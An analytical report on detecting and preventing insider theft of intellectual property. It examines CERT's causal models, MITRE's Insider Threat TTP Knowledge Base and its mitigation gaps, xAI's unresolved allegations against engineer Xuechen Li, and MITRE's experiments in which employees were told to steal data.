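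Unlike a chain, a causal model can also include loops. CERT's researchers have described a "trust trap", in which managers who trust their staff monitor them less, discover fewer problems, and so trust them more. A lack of alarms is then very weak evidence that no theft is occurring. In the opposite loop, heavy monitoring may make employees feel distrusted, and some may become resentful enough to justify more monitoring.

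The weakness of causal models is that most of the causes are ordinary. Many people take pride in their work, get turned down for promotion and look for other jobs. TechTarget warned that an employee who shows some of the traits in CERT's models is not necessarily a malicious insider, and recommended using them to assess which positions are at risk. An alarm for "feels ownership of the product" would flag most good engineers at an AI developer.

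### Controls for motive, access and departure

CERT's guide is for a broader audience than the Lockheed Martin table. Along with IT and security staff, it names managers, human resources, lawyers, physical security, data owners and software engineers. The table below matches five of the guide's 22 practices to CERT's models of theft.

| Point in CERT's models | Practice (number in the guide) | Where it falls short |
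|---|---|---|
| Joining the company, and later signs of trouble | From hiring onward, monitor and respond to suspicious or disruptive behavior (4) | Many insiders are honest when hired and never disruptive |
| A grievance | Anticipate and manage negative issues in the work environment (5) | Someone can steal without a grievance |
| A weak bond with the employer | Adopt positive incentives (21) | The evidence is mostly correlational |
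| A need for colleagues' access | Enforce separation of duties and least privilege (15) | It leaves the thief's own work exposed |
| Leaving | Develop a comprehensive termination procedure (20) | It comes after any earlier theft |

None of these five appears in Hutchins and colleagues' table of controls. A team working only from that table would have no reason to talk to the personnel department, which is usually the first to know about a resignation, demotion or dispute.

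How well separation of duties and least privilege work depends on which of CERT's models applies. Separation of duties splits a sensitive task between people, and least privilege gives each person only the access their job requires. Together they do little against an entitled independent, who wants files their job already requires them to access, but much more against an ambitious leader, who has to recruit someone for every part they can't reach.

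Each colleague the leader tries to recruit adds to the risk of being reported. If each has a 20 percent chance of reporting the approach, a leader who needs three of them faces a 49 percent chance that at least one will (1 − 0.8³). The kill chain relies on similar arithmetic, with stages instead of people. Defenders benefit from this risk only if staff know whom to tell and expect to be believed, and the leader can also lower it by choosing recruits carefully.

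Hiring checks can catch a forged degree or an undisclosed link to a competitor, but the grievance in CERT's model usually arises on the job. Reidy's espionage cases also suggest that the problem develops after hiring. Practice 4 allows for this by continuing after hiring, when it relies on managers to notice disruptive behavior and act on it rather than wait for the person to leave.

Positive incentives have the least in common with the kill chain. CERT studied whether insider incidents were less frequent where employees felt supported by the organization, engaged in their jobs and connected to their colleagues. Gardner and colleagues report a negative correlation between perceived organizational support and insider misbehavior. This fits the theory that people who feel well treated are less inclined to harm their employer. But people who misbehave may also rate their employer more harshly,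 or bad management may produce both unhappy staff and lax controls. Treating employees well is worthwhile whichever explanation is right, but the correlation doesn't justify cutting technical controls.

Termination procedures have the strongest support of the five, because they rest on the timing finding and on dates that courts and employers record reliably. They can include the 30-day review, returning devices and closing accounts. The guide acknowledges that no set of practices is complete: "not all insiders can be stopped."

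### xAI's allegations against Xuechen Li

The case of Xuechen Li, an engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is a useful test of CERT's models because it came years after CERT published them. The case is unresolved, and Li has denied wrongdoing. The following account comes largely from xAI's *Complaint* (2025).

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped develop and train its model, Grok. In the summer of 2025, xAI arranged two sales of his shares, worth about $7 million in total. He received the money from the second sale on July 25 and, xAI alleges, copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage the same day. He resigned on July 28, and on August 1, his last day, he signed a statement that he had returned all company documents. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) described the accusation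 as theft of the "entire code base".

xAI says that Li renamed and compressed the files before uploading them and deleted his browser history and system logs. If so, he did not delete every record. On August 11, xAI found the alleged copying during a routine review of logs from its data-loss software, 17 days after the event. The company says Li later admitted taking the files, in meetings and in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present.

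| Part of the entitled independent model | xAI's account | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Large contribution to the product | Early engineer with responsibilities across the company's technology | Yes |
| Grievance or refused request | None; xAI arranged the second share sale at his request | No |
| New job | Accepted an offer from OpenAI before resigning | Yes, but the dates are disputed |
| Authorized access | Copied files from his own work laptop | Yes |
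| Theft close to departure | Copied them three days before resigning | Yes |

The model fits the case well on access and timing but less well on motive, although an employer's complaint is a poor source for the employee's grievances. xAI says it agreed to the second sale because it valued Li and wanted to keep him. None of the guide's top five stressors, including "emerging financial problems", would have singled him out before he resigned.

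The share sales would probably have been a weak warning sign, because employees sell shares for many reasons and xAI itself had helped to arrange these sales. They might look like a warning in hindsight, since an employee who has turned shares into cash has less reason to stay.

According to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, OpenAI told the court that it made Li a job offer on July 28 and that he had accepted by August 1. By that account, Li had no formal offer when the alleged copying took place, although OpenAI was already recruiting him.

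Cappelli's 30-day look-back would have suited this case well. A review on July 28 would have had to go back only three days to reach the alleged upload, and Li remained an employee until August 1. Instead, xAI relied on his signed statement and let him leave, much as Google had closed its first inquiry after Ding signed an affidavit. In its complaint, xAI attributes this to the "faith and trust" Li had built up as an early employee, which closely resembles CERT's trust trap.

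The other controls did less. xAI says it runs background checks on people who may access its data, trains staff in handling it and has them sign confidentiality agreements, but by its own account none of this stopped the copying. Its data-loss software was supposed to prevent exfiltration as well as detect it, but apparently only recorded the copying. That record survived the alleged log deletion, which is a good reason to keep logs where employees can't reach them.

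xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging a broader scheme. Eight engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession, and xAI accused another of them, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying source code too. OpenAI said Fraiture deleted the material before he joined. The alleged scheme resembles the ambitious leader model, but with the leader outside the company. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit for good, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to divulge secrets, and noted that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work. A cluster of departures to one competitor may therefore justify a closer look at what people took, but it does not establish that anyone organized them.

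xAI's separate suit against Li was still pending at that point. In September 2025, Lin had granted the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which told him to hand over his devices and accounts for examination. It also barred him from generative AI work at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that its information was gone. OpenAI withdrew its offer. According to Li's own filings, the FBI had searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and he invoked his right against self-incrimination. Lin ruled that he could do so question by question.

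A temporary order is not a finding of liability, so under CERT's inclusion rule the case would stay out of the collection unless xAI wins or a criminal court convicts Li. A settlement could keep it out permanently, even if the allegations were well founded.

### Star employees and several pathways

A valued engineer with no recorded grievance is less unusual than CERT's models might suggest. In *The prince of insiders*, Whitty, Ruddy and colleagues (2024) used court documents to examine 86 cases of IP theft and found several pathways to the theft, none of them linear. Some of the thieves had been star employees.

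The researchers first used large language models to assess the insiders' personalities from the documents. They then applied behavior sequence analysis, which breaks each case into events and counts how often one event follows another. For example, if resignation follows a job offer more often than chance would predict, the method links the two events. The links form a map with branches and loops that can show different routes to theft.

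This supports CERT's decision to use more than one model and suggests that two may still be too few. It also makes any control that waits for a particular sequence of events less reliable. A company that looks for poor performance, then a dispute, then copying will overlook the top performer who gets a good offer and leaves on friendly terms. Managers may be slower to suspect such a person and may have given them unusually wide access.

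With 86 cases, the study has a larger sample than CERT's 48, but it shares the bias toward people who ended up in court. Its sequences, where they are based on dated events, are more reliable than its personality assessments. Court documents describe people in order to prove or disprove an accusation, so a language model that reads them may pick up the prosecutor's description of a defendant along with the defendant's real traits.

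### A simulated company for testing detectors

Court files seldom contain the months of computer logs that a detection system needs, and companies rarely publish their own. CERT therefore worked with the company ExactData to produce a synthetic test dataset. It contains logs of logins, emails, web browsing, file copying and USB drive use at an imaginary organization, along with job titles and personality scores for the simulated staff. The designers inserted a few malicious insiders and recorded which events belonged to them, so researchers can check whether a detector finds the right people.

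One inserted insider starts browsing job websites, approaches a competitor and then copies data to a USB drive much more often than before. Another begins working after hours and uploads files to WikiLeaks. A third, a disgruntled system administrator, installs a program to record a supervisor's keystrokes. The job seeker closely resembles CERT's entitled independent, so a detector that catches this insider can recognize theft as CERT describes it but may miss a thief who behaves differently.

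The proportion of insiders also affects how good a detector looks. Release 4.2 has 70 insiders among 1,000 employees, far more than any real company would expect, while release 6.2 has 5 among 4,000. A detector that catches 80 percent of insiders and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else would flag 56 insiders and about 47 innocent employees on release 4.2, which sounds usable, but 4 insiders and about 200 innocent employees on release 6.2.

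Simulated employees are probably also easier to predict than real ones, who change projects, cover for colleagues and copy large folders for undocumented reasons. Court cases involve real people but lack the detailed logs that synthetic data provides. To get such logs of real thefts, researchers would have to record employees at work while some of them took data.

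## MITRE's Insider Threat TTP Knowledge Base

Companies that catch an insider often have logs of what the person did but seldom share them. In February 2022, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a nonprofit research group that companies fund and take part in, published the Insider Threat TTP Knowledge Base, a catalog drawn from such cases. It lists techniques that insiders have used on computer systems under their ATT&CK names and numbers, so a security team that already uses ATT&CK against outsiders can compare insider and outsider techniques directly. The catalog also reuses ATT&CK's advice on preventing each technique, much of which MITRE wrote with outsiders in mind.

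### The contributors and their case files

A trade article from the launch, *MITRE partners build insider threat knowledge base*, names Citigroup, Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Verizon and JPMorgan Chase among the supporters. CrowdStrike probably supplied more cases than most. CrowdStrike (2022) quotes Jon Baker, then the Center's director of research, saying that the company contributed "a significant amount of the data" needed to start the catalog. Next DLP's press release on the expanded version of March 2024 lists Next DLP, CrowdStrike, HCA Healthcare, JPMorgan Chase, Lloyds Banking Group, Microsoft and Verizon Business as partners.

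Next DLP and CrowdStrike sell software that detects insider threats, and both used the catalog to advertise it. Their cases will tend to contain the behavior that such software records, though the cases may still be sound. Microsoft is the only company on either list that trains large AI models, so theft from AI developers may be rare or missing in the data.

Contributors send cases through a portal that verifies and then removes their identity. In Healthcare IT News' *Get a handle on insider threats with industry intel*, Suneel Sundar of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense says the Center collects "the bare minimum that will allow us to do analysis", so that contributors don't embarrass themselves or damage a legal case. According to the Center's *Knowledge Base*, each submission lists the insider's techniques in sequence, with timestamps, the type of log and the data source that revealed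 each technique. It also includes a case summary and facts about the suspect.

CERT accepts a case only after a court has ruled against the insider. The Center has no such rule, so a company can submit a theft it handled quietly by firing someone. But outsiders cannot check an anonymous case, whereas anyone can read a court file. Both collections also miss insiders who were never caught. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) describes its catalog as limited to "detected and documented" actions.

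### "Green = seen"

ATT&CK's main display is a grid with a column for each tactic and a cell for each technique. The Center colors a cell green if the technique appears in the submitted cases, and calls the result the "green = seen" chart. Sundar said one sighting is enough to put a technique in the catalog. A separate heatmap shows how often each technique occurred.

A defender can infer much less from a cell that isn't green than from a green one. If, hypothetically, insiders used a technique in 2 percent of cases and the Center had 100 cases, the chance that the technique appears in none of them would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. If companies noticed the technique only half the time, that chance would rise to 37 percent.

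The Center wanted to record only what insiders did, not what they would or could do. Baker argued in the launch article that security teams lose focus when they imagine everything possible, and he quoted Frederick the Great: "He who defends everything defends nothing." He also warned against building a defense around the latest case in the news. For example, a company that had read only about Ding might concentrate on stopping engineers from pasting text into notes.

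The catalog leaves out anything that a security operations center (SOC), the team that monitors an organization's computer systems for attacks, could not observe. This is practical, because a SOC has the logs and can act on a list of techniques. But 29 percent of the exfiltration methods in CERT's list were paper and speech, which the catalog would leave out no matter how much more data was collected. Another MITRE team argues in *Our Approach* that a "cyber-first" insider program is not enough.

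### Two ways of counting the techniques

The published figures make the catalog's growth look larger than it was. *More Threat Informed in More Ways With More Defenders* (Sundar, 2024) reports 31 techniques and 20 sub-techniques in the first version, and 47 techniques and 29 sub-techniques in the second. A sub-technique is a more specific form of a technique, and ATT&CK identifies it by adding a decimal to the technique's ID. For example, Valid Accounts is T1078, and the use of a company-wide domain account is T1078.002.

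A table in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Identifying and Mitigating Threats* has 76 rows, which match the published 47 and 29 exactly, but some techniques occupy more than one row. Valid Accounts has three because ATT&CK places it under several tactics. The first 54 rows seem to be the 2022 version, since they go through the tactics in order before the sequence restarts, and the launch article also gave a count of 54.

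| Version | Published count | Rows in the table | Different identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 techniques, 20 sub-techniques | 32 and 22 | 30 and 20 |
| 2024 | 47 techniques, 29 sub-techniques | 47 and 29 | 43 and 27 |

The 2022 figures nearly match a count without duplicates, but the 2024 figures include duplicates. Without them, the catalog grew from 50 entries to 70, a rise of 40 percent, not the 49 percent calculated from the published numbers. Sundar also gives 36 mitigations, ATT&CK's term for preventive measures, but the table contains 35. These differences matter little to defenders unless they use the totals to claim a percentage of "coverage".

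### Ordinary tools and a pile of files

The Center found that insiders routinely use unsophisticated techniques and their existing access. According to CrowdStrike's summary, most insiders were after data. They commonly took it out through removable media, email or cloud storage, and they also took data from cloud storage.

The first version labeled techniques "Frequent", "Moderate" or "Infrequent". These labels help a team decide what to work on first, but the team can't turn them into probabilities. Still, email and removable media are also the top exfiltration methods in CERT's court cases. The agreement between court files and company logs is decent evidence that these methods are common, even if some thefts appear in both.

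Another finding is that insiders routinely "stage" data, gathering it in one place before sending it out. Sundar told Healthcare IT News that a SOC might see "download, download, download, download" over hours or days, followed by one package leaving the network. That gives defenders some time to act before the data leaves. Sundar also said that email, USB drives and cloud storage all have legitimate uses, which makes it harder to catch insiders as they send data out.

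Someone stealing model weights might spend less time on staging, because the weights are already in a few very large files. The thief might still have to copy them from a protected server to a machine that is easier to exfiltrate them from.

### Nine facts about a suspect

Version 2 added what the Center calls observable human indicators. MITRE (2024) describes them as a new data source to help identify insiders. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Definitions* limits them to objective or quantifiable facts about a person, their job or their role. It excludes beliefs, feelings and opinions, along with race, religion, sex, age, disability and similar characteristics. CrowdStrike lists nine:

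- whether the person has elevated privileges, such as an administrator's
- whether the organization was already monitoring them
- whether they telework
- whether they are on a performance improvement plan, a formal period in which they have to do better
- the turnover rate in their role
- their time at the company
- their management level
- their seniority
- their government security clearance

In CERT's models, it matters whether an employee felt cheated out of a raise. A company can answer the Center's questions from personnel records, without asking managers to guess at anyone's state of mind. That makes the answers easier to compare between companies and probably fairer to the employee, but the questions leave out much of what CERT considers a cause of theft.

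Several of the indicators measure opportunity. Administrators can do more damage than other staff, and people with clearances can reach more secrets, regardless of intent. Only the performance plan comes close to indicating a grievance, and it would miss the star employees whom Whitty and colleagues found among IP thieves.

The Center hopes to learn which "types of individuals" are more likely to become insider threats, but its cases, like CERT's, include no honest employees for comparison. Suppose 60 percent of the suspects teleworked. If 60 percent of all staff did too, teleworkers would be no more likely than other staff to be suspects. If only 20 percent of all staff did, teleworkers would be six times as likely.

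The monitoring indicator may be more useful for checking the data than for predicting theft. A company that was already watching someone would probably record more of their techniques. If monitored suspects have much longer lists of techniques than unmonitored ones, some of the difference will come from the monitoring.

### Insiders who scan, persist and move sideways

The catalog gives some reason to doubt that insiders skip the early stages of an attack. Its entries cover all 14 tactics that the launch article lists, from reconnaissance to impact. Some insiders scanned networks for targets, set up new accounts or obtained hacking tools. Others raised their privileges, exploited flaws in internal services or installed remote access software. Reidy said that no spy in 20 years of cases had needed hacking tools. However, his evidence was about espionage, and the catalog also includes data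 destruction, disk wiping and financial theft.

However, the chart pools many cases, so seven insiders who each used two tactics could together turn all 14 columns green without any of them carrying out a full attack. The chart shows only whether each technique occurred. The submissions contain the sequence for each case, which could show how often insiders go through several stages.

ATT&CK's labels also make some insiders look more like intruders than they were. ATT&CK lists Valid Accounts under initial access, among other tactics, so an employee's ordinary login before a theft can count as initial access even though the employee didn't break in. Trusted Relationship, another initial access technique, covers access through a partner such as an IT contractor. If the thief is the contractor's own technician, that access may be through a connection the company set up for the contractor.

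Controls on early stages will therefore catch some insiders, particularly those who want something beyond their own access. But a team can't assume that every insider will encounter those controls. Hutchins and colleagues could make that assumption about an intruder, who had to complete seven stages.

### Seventeen entries with little to offer

The mitigation table is the part of the catalog most useful for control derivation. A team can look up a technique and read off the measures that ATT&CK recommends against it. For ten of the 70 different entries, it will find nothing:

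- data staged (T1074), and its sub-technique for staging on the local machine
- data from a network shared drive (T1039)
- screen capture (T1113)
- file deletion
- system shutdown or reboot
- system network configuration discovery, and its sub-technique for checking the internet connection
- resource hijacking, such as mining cryptocurrency on the employer's computers
- event-triggered execution, which makes code run when something else happens on the computer

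The last gap is smaller than it looks, because a sub-technique of event-triggered execution has three mitigations. The first three gaps matter more. The Center found that staging is routine, yet the table lists no mitigation for it. Copying files into a folder, opening a shared drive and taking a screenshot are ordinary uses of an office computer, so it is hard to stop a thief from doing them without also stopping people who are doing their jobs.

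The table leaves out some measures a company could take. For example, a document viewer that blocks screenshots could have slowed Ding down, but a team that took an empty cell to mean "nothing can be done" would never consider one.

Another seven entries have only one mitigation, "pre-compromise" (M1056). The seven include active scanning (T1595), establishing accounts and obtaining tools. ATT&CK uses this category for measures, such as reducing the information a company exposes to the internet, that apply to the stage before attackers gain access. Employees don't go through this stage, since they receive access on their first day.

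Active scanning shows how this can mislead a team. Removing details from the company's public website won't hinder someone who scans the network from inside the office. ATT&CK has better advice under a related technique, network service discovery, for which the table lists intrusion prevention, dividing the network into separate parts and turning off unneeded services. A team would find this advice only if it realized that it shouldn't be looking under "active scanning".

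Of the 70 entries, 17 (24 percent) have either no mitigation or only "pre-compromise." These include nine of the 20 identifiers new in 2024, compared with eight of the first 50. The numbers are small, but as companies sent in more cases, the Center seems to have seen more insider behavior that ATT&CK has little advice on preventing.

### The rightful owner of a valid account

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense assumed that "many or most" of the mitigations would help against both outsiders and insiders, and expected some differences. Later on the same page, it makes a stronger claim: "All mitigations for ATT&CK for enterprise are relevant to insider threats." Valid Accounts is a good technique for testing this claim, because most insiders use it and the table lists seven mitigations for it. ATT&CK usually describes the technique as used by an attacker who has obtained someone else's password,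 so the test is whether these mitigations would restrain a person who logs in with their own.

| Mitigation | How it works against a stolen account | Does it restrain the owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Password policies (M1027) | Replace default passwords and make others harder to guess | No |
| User training (M1017) | Teaches staff to refuse login prompts they didn't trigger | No, since the owner did trigger the prompt |
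| Active Directory configuration (M1015) | Turns off old login methods that can't ask for a second proof of identity | No |
| Application developer guidance (M1013) | Keeps passwords out of program code | No, though it protects colleagues' accounts |
| Account use policies (M1036) | Block logins from unapproved devices or places | Partly, by keeping the owner on machines the company can monitor |
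| Privileged account management (M1026) | Limits the number and power of administrator accounts | Partly, if the owner is an administrator |
| User account management (M1018) | Removes accounts and permissions that nobody needs | Partly, by limiting the account to what the job requires |

Four of the seven do nothing to stop the account's owner, because they check whether the person at the keyboard is the employee, and here it is. The other three limit what the account can do. Account management is probably the most valuable, and it would keep an engineer out of another team's files. But it can't take away the files the engineer works on, which CERT found are what IP thieves typically steal.

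If an insider borrows a colleague's account, however, all seven measures might help, because the insider is in much the same position as an outsider with a stolen password. The Center's submission form has no field for whose account the suspect used, and insiders' use of their own accounts and of colleagues' accounts has the same ATT&CK number, so a team can't tell from the catalog which one it mostly needs to prepare for.

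The rest of the table has the same problem. Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, appears against 13 of the 70 entries, second only to user account management, with 16. An employee can pass this check because they have the phone. Data loss prevention, which tries to stop sensitive files from leaving, appears against only five entries.

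The Center for Threat-Informed Defense defines a mitigation as something that can prevent a technique "from being successfully executed". By that standard, the Center's statement is wrong for password policies when a thief uses their own password. The statement can be defended if "relevant" is read loosely, since an insider could use any technique, including logging in with a colleague's password. It would be more accurate to say that every mitigation might help against some insider, depending on what access that person already has.

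Some mitigations work almost equally well against insiders and outsiders. Backups let a company recover from data destruction whether a stranger or an administrator wiped the disks, provided the administrator couldn't wipe the backups too. Disabling USB storage stops both an engineer and an intruder from using it. These measures don't depend on identifying the attacker, so they need less adjustment for insiders.

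### Xuechen Li's alleged steps in the catalog

xAI's allegations against Xuechen Li, which he denies, show what a team would get from the table in a concrete case. The assignment of techniques below is an interpretation, since the Center has not published one.

| Alleged step | Closest ATT&CK technique | Mitigations in the Center's table | Likely effect on an employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took files from his work laptop | Data from Local System | Data loss prevention | Strong if it blocks the copying, weak if it only records it |
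| Renamed them | Masquerading | Six, including antivirus and code signing | Little, because most are for disguised malware |
| Compressed them | Archive Collected Data | Audit | May reveal the compression but won't prevent it |
| Uploaded them to personal storage | Exfiltration Over Web Service | Restricting web content, data loss prevention | Strong if the company blocks personal storage |
| Deleted logs | Indicator Removal | Encryption, remote data storage, file permissions | Copies of the logs elsewhere survive |

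The table does fairly well here, and much better than Lockheed Martin's. It points to the upload, where a control could have stopped the alleged theft, and to remote storage for logs. The weak rows cover preparing the files, which people also do when sending a large attachment to a colleague.

All of these controls act on the files or the logs. The 35 mitigations don't include reviewing what a departing employee has copied or talking with the personnel department, so a team would have to get those ideas from CERT's guide.

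### Detection where prevention runs out

A second table on the Center's page lists data sources for detecting the techniques. The catalog is more useful for detection than for prevention, because ten of its 70 entries have no mitigation but only one, acquiring access from someone else who already has it, has no data source. The ten without a mitigation all have at least one data source. Staging, for example, leaves traces in file activity and in the commands a user runs.

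But recording an action doesn't show whether it is theft. In 2024, Sundar announced research on "ambiguous techniques", whose traces are not enough to tell whether the intent was malicious. His example was system network configuration discovery, which means looking up a computer's network settings. The Center had added that technique to the insider catalog two months earlier, and it is one of the ten without a mitigation.

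The later research adds context to the ambiguous event. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, that context can be details of the technique, the surrounding circumstances, or the chain of techniques before and after it. In 2026 the Center added a method for scoring log sources, with higher scores for rich, timely data and lower scores for noisy data, so that a team can choose a small set of logs worth collecting. The project isn't specifically about insiders, but ambiguity is worst in insider cases.

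Chains can shorten the list of suspects. Suppose that in one month, 20 percent of a company's 10,000 employees download an unusual number of files, 10 percent compress a large folder, and 10 percent upload something to cloud storage. An alarm for the downloads alone would flag 2,000 people. If the three actions were independent, only 0.2 percent, or 20 people, would do all of them. They aren't independent, because someone sending a finished project to a client does all three for a good reason, so the real list would be longer than 20 but still far easier to review than 2,000 names.

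This keeps one useful part of the kill chain, the idea that several events together can mean more than each one separately. It doesn't require an insider to pass through any particular stage, but it will still miss an insider who takes one file in one step.

### A catalog from 2024

The catalog has not had a new version since its expansion in version 2.0.0, which RepositoryStats' *center-for-threat-informed-defense / insider-threat-ttp-kb* dates to March 5, 2024. The project's files last changed that September, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Insider Threat TTP Knowledge Base*. In 2026 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Insider Threat* page still listed only the two versions.

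The catalog uses version 14 of ATT&CK. MITRE issues two major versions a year, so by late 2026 the catalog was about six versions behind. ATT&CK for business networks now has 15 tactics, one more than the catalog covers.

MITRE ATT&CK technique numbers tend to last. *Data Staged*, for example, was still T1074 in August 2026. But in version 18, released in October 2025, MITRE replaced the data-source category with "detection strategies", so a team has to translate the data-source numbers in the Center's detection table before using it. The mitigations may have changed too, so cells that were empty in 2024 are worth checking against the current ATT&CK page.

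The Center acknowledges that projects built on ATT&CK "fall behind and become outdated" with each release, and it offers a free set of tools, ATT&CK Sync, for updating them. A team could use these tools to convert the old entries, but only new cases from companies can show what insiders have started doing since 2024.

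## MITRE's experiments with employees told to steal

Case files describe real thieves but rarely record what their honest colleagues did on their computers in the same weeks. A MITRE team separate from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense ran three experiments to record both. In each, the team gave employees a task on a working corporate network, told some they were doing it for their employer and others that they were stealing, and compared the logs. It concluded that models of outside attackers don't work for insiders, which conflicts with the Center's ATT&CK-based catalog.

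| | 2008 | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 61 | 150 | 150 |
| Setting | A borrowed laptop | The office | Remote work |
| Task | Search and collect | Search and collect | Search, collect and exfiltrate |
| Groups | Benign, malicious | Benign, malicious | Benign, malicious, malicious with cyber expertise |

### Sixty-one employees and a cover story

MITRE's researchers had worked since 2002 on detecting insiders who misuse legitimate access, and had built a prototype called Elicit to help analysts identify suspects. That work led them to study how malicious insiders use information differently from other employees, according to *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets* (Caputo, Maloof and Stephens, 2009).

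*Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness* (Caputo, Stephens and colleagues, 2009) describes the first experiment. The researchers recruited 61 MITRE employees from administrative, technical and managerial jobs and told them the study was testing software against keystroke logging, so that they would consent to monitoring without learning the real reason for it. The deception was necessary because the researchers could ask some participants to behave maliciously, but asking the control group not to would have revealed the study's purpose. The person who ran the sessions didn't know the hypotheses either.

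The researchers assigned the roles at random. In both roles, the participant had run into money trouble. In the malicious role, the participant could get a better-paid job elsewhere only by bringing inside information about a sensitive contract. In the benign role, the participant researched a topic for a high-profile internal team and could earn a promotion and a raise. Everyone had ten hours over seven days and handed in the results on a CD.

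The malicious participants tended to run more searches, download as many documents as they could find and keep them whole. They delivered 375 megabytes on average, compared with 69 for the benign participants, who spent more time selecting and organizing. Caputo and colleagues call the two styles "grab and go" and "synthesize and organize". The malicious group also showed signs of trying to avoid the monitoring, while the benign group showed no significant signs.

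The assignment, rather than malice, may explain some of the difference. Someone hoping for a promotion has a reason to write a good summary, while a competitor would probably accept the raw documents. An honest employee backing up a project before a laptop repair would also copy the files without summarizing them. The contrast is even less useful for model weights, because nobody summarizes a weights file. An engineer who moves a model between servers for work copies all of it, as a thief would.

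Participants used borrowed laptops because they would not accept monitoring software on their own machines. This was another weakness, because the researchers never saw the theft mixed in with a normal day's work.

The 2018 experiment used 150 employees in their offices. By then, most insider threat programs had user activity monitoring (UAM) software, which records what people do on their computers, but lacked evidence about what to look for. MITRE's *Malicious Insiders’ Information Search and Collection Indicators from UAM* describes its goal as finding characteristics that separate malicious users from normal ones. Security people call these potential risk indicators, meaning observable acts or events that they think make insider harm more likely. The participants searched for and collected sensitive information but did not remove it from the network.

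### The 2021 design

Removing the information was part of the task in 2021. In MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024), the team says it asked 150 employees to find sensitive internal information, collect it, send it off the network and "not get caught". All of them were working remotely because of the pandemic. They belonged to three groups:

- Benign participants sent the information out as part of their everyday job supporting a government customer.
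- Malicious participants had a nearly identical scenario, except that they sent the information to a competitor.
- "Super malicious" participants had the malicious scenario and also had deep expertise in attacking and defending computer systems. There were 50 of them, according to MITRE's *Identifying and Reverse Engineering Data-Driven Cyber Risk Indicators*.

Sensors on the computers and the network recorded each participant during the week of the task, the week before and the week after. They covered files, email, instant messages, web browsing, printing, the clipboard, attached devices and more. The researchers also asked participants in interviews and questionnaires what they had done and why. The data totaled more than 10 terabytes, or roughly 67 gigabytes per person.

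The interviews helped because a log may show that someone copied a file but not whether they were gathering material or hiding it. The researchers also had a record of each person's ordinary work from the week before the task, which they didn't have in 2008.

The design lacks a group of experts with benign intent. MITRE can study intent by comparing benign with malicious participants, and expertise by comparing malicious with super malicious participants. But if the experts' logs look strange, the cause could be the theft or the way security specialists normally use computers. Logs from the week before the task help separate the two, but they don't show how an honest expert would have sent the same information to a customer.

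### One hundred techniques, many within the rules

*Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) summarizes three more analyses, for which MITRE received funding in 2023. From the interviews and questionnaires, the team identified 24 techniques for exfiltrating data and 76 for avoiding discovery or blame. MITRE gives the detailed list only to people who run insider risk programs. Many of the techniques broke no rules, and colleagues used some of them every day for legitimate work. This supports Reidy's view of insiders with evidence from outside his espionage cases.

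The logs recorded many of the exfiltration techniques, but the team struggled to tell malicious use from legitimate use. That isn't surprising, since the benign participants were sending the same kind of information off the same network, and the main difference was who received it. MITRE concludes that detecting exfiltration in isolation is unlikely to be worth its cost, and that companies should concentrate on the riskier activity that comes before it. The team also lists data loss prevention as "not helpful" for detecting insider risk.

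This conclusion depends on honest employees having a reason to send similar material out. Consultants and government contractors routinely send such material. At an AI developer that never installs its models on customers' machines, hardly anyone should need to send weights off the network, so one such transfer would be much stronger evidence of theft. MITRE's conclusion is also about detection, so it isn't an argument against blocking uploads to personal accounts, which requires no judgment of intent.

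Search and collection were more revealing, because malicious participants did both differently from benign participants who did the same task as part of their job. To see whether remote work changed the indicators, the team combined the 2018 and 2021 data, with 8,626 different computer activities, and found that most indicators worked for both remote and office staff. This agreement is encouraging because it comes from two groups of 150 people three years apart. It is weaker evidence about the effect of remote work, since the year, the people and the exfiltration step also changed.

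Most of the indicators needed data from the employee's computer that a company can't get by watching its network. About half of the entries in Lockheed Martin's table of controls work on the network, so a team that bought only those would miss most of the indicators.

However, this finding suits DTEX, which sells software for monitoring employees' computers and ran the 2021 study with MITRE under the sponsorship of the Australian Cyber Collaboration Centre. DTEX has also added the indicators to its product. The finding may still be right, since copying text to the clipboard, for example, creates no network traffic. But it would be more convincing if researchers with no commercial interest in the result reproduced it.

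MITRE also advises against treating late or early working hours as a warning sign unless they are egregious. One of the insiders in CERT's simulated dataset starts working after hours, so a detector trained on that data could learn to rely on a sign that MITRE considers poor.

MITRE also calls anomaly detection, which looks for unusual behavior, unhelpful. The FBI got some signal from comparing people with their own past behavior, but too little for a reliable alarm, so the two results don't really conflict.

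### Six million sequences

Analysts who use the kill chain rely on the order of steps to reconstruct an intrusion. If insiders also acted in a typical order, a detector could look for that order even when each action was innocent on its own. The third of the 2023 analyses tests this idea most directly. MITRE asked, in effect, whether doing A, then B, then C is a better sign of malice than doing A, then C, then B.

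The team used n-grams, which are runs of *n* items in a row. In the log "search, open, copy, print", the two-item runs are search-open, open-copy and copy-print, and the three-item runs are search-open-copy and open-copy-print. The team produced 5,957,005 different sequences from 8,000 activities it had already identified as potential risk indicators. Only 13 of the sequences looked potentially useful for identifying malicious participants.

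Even some of the 13 may be flukes. Suppose that half of the participants were malicious and that each sequence occurred in exactly 20 people. A sequence unrelated to malice would have a 0.5²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of occurring only in malicious participants. Among nearly six million sequences, about six would do so by luck. MITRE's summary doesn't explain how the team chose the 13 or whether it tested them on new people.

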